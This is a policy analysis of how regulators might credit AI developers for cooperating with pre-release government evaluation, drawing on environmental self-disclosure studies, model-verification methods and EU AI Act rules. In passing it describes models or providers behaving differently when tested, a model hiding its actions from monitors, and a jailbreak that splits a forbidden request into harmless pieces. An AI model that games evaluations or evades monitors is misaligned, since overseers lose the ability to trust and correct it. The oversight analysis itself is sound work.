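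The public still gains something from the larger credit if the careless developer has to fix its faults to earn it. But the regulator could not use the record to decide which company to inspect less. Supporters want credit both to draw developers into testing and to identify the trustworthy ones, but a credit large enough to draw developers in may be too large to show which ones are trustworthy.

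In this example the credit has to be worth between $5 million and $40 million. A real regulator would not know either limit, and some kinds of credit are hard to keep within them. If a product earns $10 million a day, launching it a week earlier brings in up to $70 million, which would attract even the careless developer. Skipping one routine inspection might be worth less than $5 million, which would attract nobody.

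The careless developer's cost also depends on what counts as cooperation. If the developer could earn the credit by sending evaluators a finished product two days before launch, the evaluators would find few of its faults, and cooperating might cost the developer $6 million instead of $40 million. A $20 million credit would then attract both developers. The credit could also fail to attract a small, careful company. If cooperating fully meant taking its only security team off other work, the company might lose $25 million, so it would decline, and the regulator would wrongly group it with the careless.

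In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) apply this reasoning to American environmental programmes. They argue that agencies often ask so little of participants that participation stops being informative. For example, the EPA promoted its WasteWise programme as free and flexible, and a company could join by completing a short online form.

A signed testing agreement has the same weakness. By mid-2026 every large American developer except Meta had one. If half of all developers are careful, and 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones sign, a developer that signs has about a 51% chance of being careful, up from 50%. Deeper access could be much more informative. If 80% of careful developers but only 20% of careless ones give evaluators a version of their model without safeguards a month before launch, a developer that does so has an 80% chance of being careful,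 up from 50%.

Refusing to sign would be more informative than signing because, on the same assumptions, a developer that refuses has only a one-in-three chance of being careful. But when only one company has not signed, a regulator would first have to rule out other explanations, such as a disagreement over the terms.

### Firms that reported their own violations

The best evidence on costly cooperation comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995. A company that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains that the company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so it cannot profit from doing so deliberately and then confessing. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

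Reporting under this policy is a harder signal to send than joining WasteWise, because the company has to run internal audits and draw the regulator's attention to a breach of the law. A company with much worse problems might not want that attention.

Toffel and Short tested whether companies behaved better after reporting their own violations. They matched each facility that had disclosed a violation with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. Their matched sample contained 19,986 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups changed over up to five years.

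The main outcome was the number of "one-time releases" (toxic pollution from abnormal events such as a ruptured tank), which fell by 20% at the facilities that had disclosed, relative to the matched ones. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities 17% less often. Regular audits could plausibly cause the drop in releases. A New Jersey official told Toffel and Short that above-ground tanks must stand inside a barrier big enough to hold a spill, and an auditor who checks the barrier can stop a leak from spreading.

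The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records. Those with no citations in the year of disclosure or the two years before it had 23% fewer one-time releases than similar facilities that did not disclose. Among facilities with at least one recent citation, the difference was 7%, which could easily have been chance. The gap between these two results is borderline, with about a 6% probability of arising by chance. Regulators seem to have noticed the pattern, because they inspected the clean disclosers 23% less often but did not detectably reduce inspections of the others.

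In a revised version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) reported that disclosers also complied better with regulations, and concluded that the lighter enforcement seemed warranted. This supports giving credit for cooperation, but the evidence is limited because the facilities themselves report one-time releases to the EPA. A company that became laxer about reporting would look cleaner than it was.

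Selection could explain part of the result. If a company hires a better environmental manager, she may both report old violations and replace the leaking tanks. Matching facilities on their past records would not account for her arrival. The disclosure would still help a regulator choose whom to inspect, because it is a sign that the plant has improved. But the regulator could not expect the same improvement from a second company that disclosed only for the credit. This matters for AI because a published credit would change who cooperates and why. Toffel and Short observed companies responding to a partly uncertain reward, since the EPA had not promised fewer inspections to companies that disclosed violations.

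### When regulators reward the wrong firms

Stafford's results for hazardous waste are less reassuring. She examined about 631,000 facilities, 325 of which had disclosed a violation in 2001, and estimated that disclosure lowered a typical facility's chance of an inspection in 2002 from 1.87% to 0.04%.

Facilities with poor records got the largest reduction in their chance of inspection. Without disclosure, a typical facility with at least one violation in the previous five years had a 15.33% chance of inspection, nearly ten times that of a facility with a clean record. After disclosure, its chance was about 0.08%, roughly the same as for a clean facility that had disclosed, so a single disclosure apparently offset its past violations.

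Stafford's study shows that regulators gave companies credit, but not whether the companies deserved it, because she did not measure whether these facilities later behaved better. She warns that a company could report a minor violation to obtain an "enforcement holiday" and then commit a more serious one. She cites earlier research by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who found that over 90% of the violations disclosed under the policy concerned reporting and recordkeeping. A plant manager could report a missing form but leave a corroded drum in place. Similarly, an AI developer could give evaluators a long list of minor bugs without mentioning the model's ability to hide its actions from monitors.

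The two studies reach different conclusions about whether disclosures by companies with bad records misled regulators. They cover different laws, and Stafford looked only one year ahead, so both findings may be right for their own settings. EPA staff also disagreed with each other. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another would be more suspicious, reasoning that a facility with one mistake probably had others.

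Few companies were exploiting the policy, since only about 5 in every 10,000 hazardous-waste facilities disclosed anything in 2001. Stafford was concerned that the EPA wanted many more to take part. Advertising the lighter inspections would be an obvious way to recruit them, but it would also attract companies that wanted only to be inspected less.

Companies seem to respond to such rewards. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) studied the EPA's 33/50 programme, in which companies volunteered to cut pollution. Their evidence supports the theory that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of participants and that companies joined partly because they expected this. This suggests that offering credit can increase participation, but it also makes participation a weaker sign of care, because some companies join for the credit.

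### Programmes that were cheap to join

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known case in which membership proved a poor guide to conduct. The industry's American trade association created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. From 1989 the association required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and safety. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Until 2002 the programme did not require outside certification of the results, and it had no penalty for failing to meet the codes.

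King and Lenox published the first major statistical assessment in 2000. In their simpler comparison, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that the second result relied on the few plants whose membership changed during the study, so it was weak evidence on whether membership affected pollution.

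Companies chose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. Those with the hardest pollution problems may have joined to get help, in which case members would look bad even if the programme worked. It's also possible that companies joined that were going to clean up anyway, which would make the programme look good even if it did nothing.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it joined Responsible Care, and then estimated the effect of membership on each plant. For example, a company has more to gain from joining if its New Jersey plant faces local pressure to cut pollution, but that pressure should not directly change pollution from its Louisiana plant. Their data covered 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001.

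On average, membership did not reduce a plant's pollution relative to its size. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose 7–9% relative to that of comparable non-members. The average plant was cutting this kind of pollution by about 6% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly a year of progress. A comparison of methods also suggested that companies that had more difficulty cutting pollution were more likely to join. A regulator that inspected members less often would therefore have reduced its scrutiny of the wrong plants.

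*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar correction for self-selection on 2,963 plants and reached a more favourable conclusion about the same programme's effect on members' safety. Companies may have had more reason to follow the safety codes, since an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. Whatever the reason, a company can improve in one area without improving in another. A developer that works openly with evaluators on cyberattacks may still be careless about biological risks or about who can copy its models.

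Outside certification did not clearly help. The programme made it mandatory in 2005, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members with non-members before and after the change. It found no statistically significant effect on accidents in 10,315 observations from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but there was evidently no large one.

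Regulators can set a stricter entry test. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982 to recognise workplaces with exemplary safety systems. Members need low injury rates, and OSHA exempts them from routine inspections. The injury-rate requirement makes membership a better signal when a site joins, but the site can deteriorate afterwards.

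The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this problem in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. GAO found no record in the programme's files that regional staff had responded, for example by reviewing whether the sites should remain members. Inspectors had recorded safety violations related to some of the deaths, including seven serious violations at one site. Some sites had kept their membership after they no longer qualified as exemplary. The U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would address the problems.

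The deaths at thirty sites show how a member can keep its credit after the conduct that earned it has ended. They do not show that members were more dangerous than other workplaces, which would require comparing death rates. Toffel and Short also note that, more than 20 years after the programme began, GAO found that OSHA still lacked the data to assess fully whether its voluntary programmes worked.

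The EPA's Performance Track programme also admitted only facilities with good records. According to Toffel and Short, the agency then helped them advertise their environmental credentials regardless of their results. A 2007 congressional letter listed this help, which included motivational posters, flags and draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign. The reward was small, but like OSHA's, it depended too little on what the company did after joining.

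Voluntary environmental programmes generally have a poor record. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 review in which Darnall and Sides concluded, from many studies, that participants did not improve more than non-participants. Some programmes with monitoring and certification have done better. This research gives regulators some reason to trust a company that has a clean record and also discloses information that could hurt it, but very little reason to trust a company because it joined a voluntary programme.

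### Why AI developers' records cannot yet settle the question

No one appears to have published a study that compares AI developers' cooperation with evaluators to their later incidents. The events of 2026 are a poor substitute. Fable 5 was suspended days after it was reportedly cleared, but this is weak evidence about whether Anthropic was less careful than its rivals, because their models may have had the same fault. OpenAI's early warning about Astra is closer to the disclosures that Toffel and Short studied, but it is a single case.

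Safety scorecards also do not show whether cooperation predicts safe conduct. If a scorecard awards points for allowing outside testing, developers that allow it will tend to get higher grades even if they are no safer in other ways. A fair comparison would leave testing out of the grade and look at separate outcomes, such as stolen models or harmful uses that the safeguards should have stopped.

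Even with good outcome data, there are too few developers to show whether cooperation predicts safe conduct. Suppose three companies cooperate fully, three do the minimum, and three of the six have a serious incident. If cooperation made no difference, each of the 20 possible groups of three companies would be equally likely to have the incidents, so there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three happened at the companies doing the minimum. Even this clearest possible result would only just meet the usual standard for statistical significance. If those companies had two of the three incidents, the result would be very weak evidence, because chance alone would give them two or more half the time.

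Researchers could count model releases instead of companies, but they would need hundreds of them. If careless developers had a serious incident after 20% of releases and careful ones after 10%, a study would need about 200 releases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six companies that each released five major models a year would take more than 13 years to produce those 400 releases. The study would actually need more than 400, because one company's releases share the same managers and security staff and so are not independent observations.

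More data would not remove two further sources of bias. Evaluators concentrate on the most capable models, which can also do the most damage. The developers of those models could therefore have both the longest cooperation records and the worst incidents without one causing the other. Cooperation also exposes flaws. If two models each have ten serious flaws, and evaluators find eight in the one they can examine closely and two in the other, the more open developer will look four times as careless.

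Regulators could reduce that second bias by measuring every developer in the same way after release. An evaluator could take the public version of each major model, spend the same number of hours attacking its safeguards, and record how many attacks succeeded and how long the developer took to block them. The evaluator would need no consent from the developer beyond ordinary access to the product. Successful attacks are much more common than disasters, so researchers would need fewer releases to find a difference.

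If Meta signed an agreement and began giving evaluators early access, researchers could also compare the change in its safeguards with the change at developers whose arrangements stayed the same, much as Toffel and Short did with factories. The comparison would be stronger if several developers changed their practices at different times. Someone would still have to audit the company to check internal matters such as protection against theft.

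For either approach, researchers would also need each developer's cooperation record for every release, and developers and evaluators keep most of that information private.

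## How a regulator can verify cooperation

A regulator that obtained a developer's cooperation record would still have to check it. A general claim such as "we worked closely with government evaluators" is too vague to check, so the regulator first has to break cooperation into specific facts. The table lists seven, with the best evidence for each.

| Fact to check | Best evidence | Who holds it |
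|---|---|---|
| The developer released the model that evaluators tested | Cryptographic fingerprints of the model files; comparison of the tested and public versions' answers | Developer and evaluator; anyone can question the public version |
| Access came early enough and lasted long enough | Access logs; the evaluator's signed statement | Developer and evaluator |
| The developer supplied a version without safeguards | The evaluator's signed statement, including how often that version refused test requests | Evaluator |
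| The developer disclosed its relevant internal results | Internal test records; a signed list of all tests run | Developer |
| The developer offered every qualifying model | Records of training runs and computing use; public launch announcements | Developer, except for the announcements |
| The developer acted on findings | Records of fixes; repeat tests | Developer holds the fixes, evaluator the tests |
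| Evaluators retested later versions | Log of changes; new fingerprints; dates of repeat tests | Developer and evaluator |

Evaluators can confirm much of this from their own files. The developer's internal results and the models it has trained are the hardest to verify, because only the developer has full records of them.

### One model from submission to release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on October 1 and opens it to a government evaluator on September 1. Heron's files contain billions of numbers called weights. Before testing starts, the developer runs the files through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a cryptographic fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The evaluator can record the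 fingerprint without keeping the files. But evaluators often send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, and unless they can watch the hashing, they have to trust that the developer fingerprinted the model they are testing.

The developer can truthfully report 30 days of access, but the evaluator's logs show only 18 useful days. The connection failed on five days, and on another seven the developer capped requests too low for the longest attack simulations. Evaluators can waste time too, and a developer should not lose credit because they spent a week on another company's model. The signed statement should therefore give the cause of each lost day.

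The evaluator also asks for a version without safeguards. Heron's developer sends one, and it refuses 60 of the evaluator's 200 harmful test requests, probably because the developer switched off the filters but left the refusal training in place. A version that answers every request could mislead the evaluator more seriously if the developer had made it less capable. To check, the evaluator can give it and ordinary Heron the same harmless programming problems. If ordinary Heron solves 80% and the version without safeguards solves 55%, tests of the weaker version probably understate the danger, though removing safeguards can itself somewhat reduce a model's abilities.

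The developer's own staff tested Heron in July and found that it could write working attack code. The evaluator cannot notice that a report is missing if it doesn't know the report exists. A regulator could ask the developer to sign a complete list of its tests for dangerous capabilities, with dates and results. Omitting a test would then be risky, because an employee might later produce the missing report, and some laws punish false safety statements. The list would still not show which tests the developer chose not to run.

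On September 14 the evaluators find that they can get past Heron's filters by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. The developer reports a fix on September 22. Its records prove that an engineer changed something, but the change may block only the exact wording the evaluators used, so the evaluators should try new variations. If 45 of 50 attacks worked before the fix and two work after it, the developer has dealt with the fault, but if 40 still work, it has mostly blocked the examples. A developer may reject a finding for good reasons, so the record should include its reply as well as any repair.

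On September 27 the developer trains Heron a little more to improve its coding, and on October 1 it releases the result. The fingerprint no longer matches. This proves that the public received a different file, but the difference may be trivial. Rounding off a model's weights to make it cheaper to run would also change the fingerprint. To find out whether the difference matters, the evaluators would have to repeat at least their most important tests, and to do so again after later updates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

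Finally, the developer has other models besides Heron. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for examining the most visible or best-behaved system while missing a riskier one, such as an internal tool with wider permissions or a version built for one customer. A regulator can compare public launches with the evaluator's list of models, but it would need the company's training records to find a model that only employees use. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the US government has classified the thresholds for the voluntary framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify.

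### Checking the product that people use

People who use Heron online are interacting with more than its weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the other parts of such a service, including hidden instructions, search tools, misuse filters and the software that runs the model. A developer can change any of them while keeping the same public name.

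Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a company's own labels could reveal changes to a system in service. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the system that produced it. In 69,600 answers, each name produced between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 19% of the answers for its name. Even dated versions, which researchers often treat as fixed, had dozens of codes. A new code may mean only that a different server answered, so the study doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed. But a regulator evidently could not use these codes to confirm that the tested system was still in service.

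Secure hardware could provide better proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can fingerprint the model it is running and sign the fingerprint, so the operator cannot alter it without detection. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme that uses this hardware to tie a model's fingerprint to an audit and its result, then publishes the proof in a public log. The hardware can also certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, which would explain some innocent mismatches between fingerprints.

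*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that matching a model's fingerprints at training, testing and deployment was one to four years from being feasible. It was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and UK AISI had tried secure hardware for evaluations by January 2026, but only on small systems outside commercial use. The method also requires the developer to install the equipment and set it up honestly.

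A regulator can check whether the public version of a model behaves like the tested one without the developer's help. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a verifier collects many one-word answers from a trusted copy of a model and later puts the same questions to the public service. Suppose Heron, asked to name any colour, answered "blue" 70 times out of 100 during testing. If the public version answers "blue" 68 times, chance could easily explain the gap. If it answers "green" 60 times, something has probably changed. The verifier calculates the gap between the two patterns of answers for each question, averages the gaps, and accepts the service as genuine if the average falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the verifier less likely to reject the real model but more likely to accept a different one.

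Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, designed a similar method specifically for regulators. It prompts a model for random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Models are bad at being random, and different configurations of the same model tend to be bad at it in different ways. With 32 requests, the method identified the right configuration out of 237 known ones 77% of the time. It was much worse at detecting new configurations. When 10% were new, it caught 41% of them, and only 23% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a regulator that checked 1,000 systems would catch about 41 of the 100 new ones and wrongly flag about 137 others. The warnings could help it decide which systems to examine, but they would be too weak to support an accusation.

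*FLIPS* assumes that the provider is not trying to cheat. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that if a provider recognises the test questions, it can adjust its product to give the expected answers.

### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen cheated in this way on emissions tests of its diesel cars. The cars' software used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory tests. It kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the American limit during a test but let them rise to as much as 40 times that limit on the road.

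Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to cars and measured their emissions on public roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

Volkswagen then pretended to cooperate. It blamed technical problems and in December 2014 began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. A regulator that gave credit for prompt repairs would have rewarded a fraud. California's regulator instead tested repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the emissions limit on the road. California and the EPA refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

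AI models may also behave differently during tests. A regulator could imitate the road test by opening ordinary customer accounts and repeating the evaluators' most important tests on the public product. The developer runs the servers and might recognise an official account, so Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that testers vary their accounts, locations and patterns of use.

An AI regulator would learn less from testing products in use than California's regulator did from testing vehicles on the road. The regulator can compare an exhaust reading with a legal limit, but an attack on Heron may fail only because the testers lacked skill. Testers also cannot learn from the public product what the version without safeguards could do.

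### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

It can be hard for outsiders to find out even whether a government had tested a model by a given date. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to explain how governments were involved in assessing their models, if at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered a question about whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

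On April 16, Google published a model card, a report on a model and its tests. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing. An update on April 28 referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them.

In July, a Member of Parliament asked the government to assess whether Google had kept its Seoul promises. The minister replied that the government expected companies to stand by their promises, but did not say whether UK AISI had received the model (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). On August 29, in an open letter from PauseAI UK (2025), 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises.

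That day Google said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after March 25, though a reader of the first statement could easily have concluded that the institute tested the model before its release. That statement could still be true, because UK AISI tests models both before and after release, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

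It took outsiders 157 days, with efforts by several journalists and a parliamentary campaign, to learn roughly when one evaluator received one model, and their only source was the company. They still did not know which version the institute received, how long it had the model or what it found.

PauseAI had a good case that Google broke its promise to explain governments' involvement, since the company did not answer direct questions about it for months. The group had a weaker case that Google violated the spirit of a promise to assess risks before release, because that promise committed developers to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Google said it had run its own tests beforehand.

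The dispute was also about what counts as a "release". Google called the March version experimental but soon offered it to all its free users. A developer could count the later production launch as the release and describe access in April as pre-deployment testing. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and a regulator should use the same definition.

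### Developers, evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

The Gemini model card shows the weakness of relying on developers' own reports. These reports, which some companies call system cards, are the quickest source and often the most detailed, but the developer decides what to include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that self-reported evaluations provide very little confidence on their own. A regulator can still use the reports as dated public claims that other evidence can contradict.

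An evaluator's report is the best source on access, because the evaluator knows when it received the model and whether its tests ran. The report is a poor source on anything the developer withheld from the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access may also hesitate to embarrass a company whose models it wants to test again.

Independent auditors can look further into a company's records. Under an accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six technology companies agreed to appoint one. They later accepted a December 31 deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Meta signed the accord, so it may have an auditor before it has a known testing agreement. A regulator could ask these auditors to confirm a developer's cooperation record while examining its safety controls. But the accord does not specify who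 chooses the auditors or what standards they must apply, as NDTV Profit notes in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Whistleblowers may be the only source for something a developer deliberately hides. An engineer who ran Heron's July test knows that it took place and may know that her employer left it off the list. But she could be mistaken about what colleagues told the evaluator, so a regulator should look for documents that support her account. A lack of whistleblowers proves little, because few employees may know about the omission and those who do may fear for their jobs.

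### How deep an audit would have to go

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the paper is unusually clear about what each level would miss.

At AAL-1, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system. They can question several versions of it, turn its filters on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but they mostly accept the company's statements without checking them and cannot detect deliberate concealment.

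AAL-2 takes months and covers more of the company. Auditors see some of a model's internal workings, interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model matches the one in use. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

An AAL-3 audit lasts for years. Auditors may examine any of the company's systems or decisions, and they track its computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. They should catch most concealment, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties are colluding.

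AAL-4 is for cases where the company may be trying hard to deceive its auditors. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing or theft. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms-control treaty.

AAL-1 could support a claim about dates, access and safeguards for one model. AAL-2 would add reasonable evidence that the developer released the tested model and did not select only its favourable internal results. A claim of full cooperation also requires evidence that the developer offered every qualifying model, which only AAL-3 could provide. A regulator that suspected deliberate fraud would need AAL-4.

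In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. So for now, a regulator should not accept any developer's claim of full cooperation, though it could accept a narrower claim about a particular model.

Cost is another reason to keep the claims narrow. The paper's rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits. If developers paid instead, the audits would have the same conflict of interest as private certification.

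### What secrecy costs

Under the American voluntary framework, even a developer's participation can remain secret. This protects commercial plans and information about cyber weaknesses, but it also prevents a state regulator from distinguishing a developer that took part and kept quiet from one that refused. An honest developer has no official document to prove its cooperation, and an evaluator that never comments on participation cannot correct a developer that exaggerates.

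The British government has been inconsistent about disclosing whether developers give UK AISI their models before release. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done so with their new models. A minister refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, after the United States suspended Anthropic's models, another minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

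The June statement suggests that a government can sometimes confirm early access without revealing anything dangerous. But if officials confirm early access only when it suits them, outsiders may wrongly take their silence about other models as a sign that the developers refused to give access.

### A minimal public certificate

A certificate of cooperation could make some of these facts public without disclosing any test result. The evaluator would issue one for every model it tested, in a standard form, and sign it. It would contain:

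- the model's name, with the fingerprints of the tested and released files;
- the dates on which the evaluator received each version, and the date on which the public could first use the model;
- the number of days on which tests could run;
- whether the developer supplied a working version without safeguards;
- whether the evaluator retested the version that the developer released.

Heron's certificate would record access from September 1, a public release on October 1, 18 useful days and two fingerprints that do not match. It would also record that the evaluator had not retested the final version. A regulator would know at once to ask about the training on September 27. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the dates alone would have settled the dispute in March 2025. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google for similar details, namely who tested each release and exactly when.

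The list leaves out whether the developer fixed the faults that evaluators found, because if a public certificate recorded an unfixed fault, attackers would know there was one to look for. The evaluator could give regulators that information in a confidential annex. The certificate also cannot cover undisclosed internal results or models that the developer never offered for testing, because the evaluator doesn't know about them. The developer would have to sign its own declaration about these and take responsibility if it was false.

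Even the fact that a model was tested can be sensitive. If the evaluator accepted only models above a classified cyber capability threshold, a certificate would reveal that a model had exceeded it. Testing some less capable models as well would make that inference less certain. The evaluator could also wait until launch day to publish the certificate, so that competitors didn't learn about an unreleased product.

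Customers might misread the certificate as a guarantee of safety, and developers would be tempted to advertise it as one. The certificate should state prominently that it records access and that the model may still be dangerous. Officials might also withhold a certificate from a company they disliked. It would help to set a fixed deadline for issuing certificates and to give developers the right to see the draft and correct factual errors.

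*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that many foreign governments will want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its use. A certificate could confirm that testing took place and under what conditions, but their regulators would still need the results, or tests of their own, to judge whether the model was safe enough.

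## What AI laws and bills say about cooperation

A certificate of cooperation is useful to a regulator only if the law lets the regulator act on it. Laws and bills on advanced AI differ in whether they require government testing, whether cooperation counts for or against a developer, and who decides. None of the main ones appears to offer a lighter penalty for voluntary pre-deployment testing. The European Union comes closest, because it gives weight to commitments developers make in a voluntary code.

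### The European Union's credit for signing a code

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The office does not have to test every model before release. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it may evaluate a model if the developer's documents leave compliance in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Before requesting access to the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

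In July 2026 the Commission set out the terms of access in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Heron's developer capped requests too low for the longest attack simulations, which could have broken that rule. The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the company to learn the test questions and prepare for them.

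A developer that refuses to give the European Commission access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. The same maximum applies to supplying misleading information and to breaking the EU AI Act's main rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot tell whether a developer is complying without reliable information.

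The credit is much vaguer. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments "made in relevant codes of practice". Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine, or by how much, and it does not mention whether the developer kept them. A developer that signed the code and honoured most of it could reasonably expect a smaller fine for one lapse. But if that lapse broke a commitment under the code, the Commission might impose a larger fine because of it.

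The Commission also takes into account commitments that a developer offers during a structured dialogue. It can make them binding, much as Commerce Secretary Lutnick held Anthropic to commitments in June 2026. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission may reopen a closed case.

Article 99 of the Act governs fines that national authorities impose for other violations, such as using AI for a banned purpose. Its factors for these fines, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, include "the degree of cooperation with the national competent authorities". This means cooperation in remedying the violation and limiting its effects, so years of helping evaluators beforehand would not obviously qualify. The factor also applies to little so far, because the July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027.

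The Commission can probably consider cooperation when it fines model developers under Article 101. A critic could argue that lawmakers meant to exclude it, since they put cooperation into Article 99 but not Article 101. But Article 101 requires a proportionate fine, and in competition cases the Commission already reduces fines for cooperation under a regulation that mentions only gravity and duration. The July implementing regulation does not settle the question, because it covers hearings, confidential files and time limits and does not mention cooperation as a reason to change a fine.

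### What signing gained, and what Meta gave up

Signing the code brings benefits even before any fine. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories "benefit from increased trust" because they are open about their safety measures. A developer that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

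In guidance on the code, the European Commission also promised that for a year from August 2, 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. It would help them comply and would not accuse them of breaking the Act. This was credit for cooperation, with a published condition and an end date, but a company could get it by signing, whether or not it then made much progress.

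The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators examine their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. These evaluators need not work for a government, so a developer could sign the code, use a private laboratory and get the Commission's trust without ever giving a model to a government evaluator. A developer that had not signed would get no express credit in Europe, even if it opened every model to the British and American evaluators.

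Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025 and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed. Signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

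Meta's refusal to sign the code was legal, and it can still sign because the code has no deadline. The AI Act applies to Meta either way. Without the code, Meta has to prove by other means that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that it may ask developers that don't sign for information and model access more often. If Meta broke a rule, the Commission would have no code commitments to weigh in setting the fine. Meta is therefore likely to face more inspection and perhaps a larger fine, though the Commission could not fine it just for refusing to sign.

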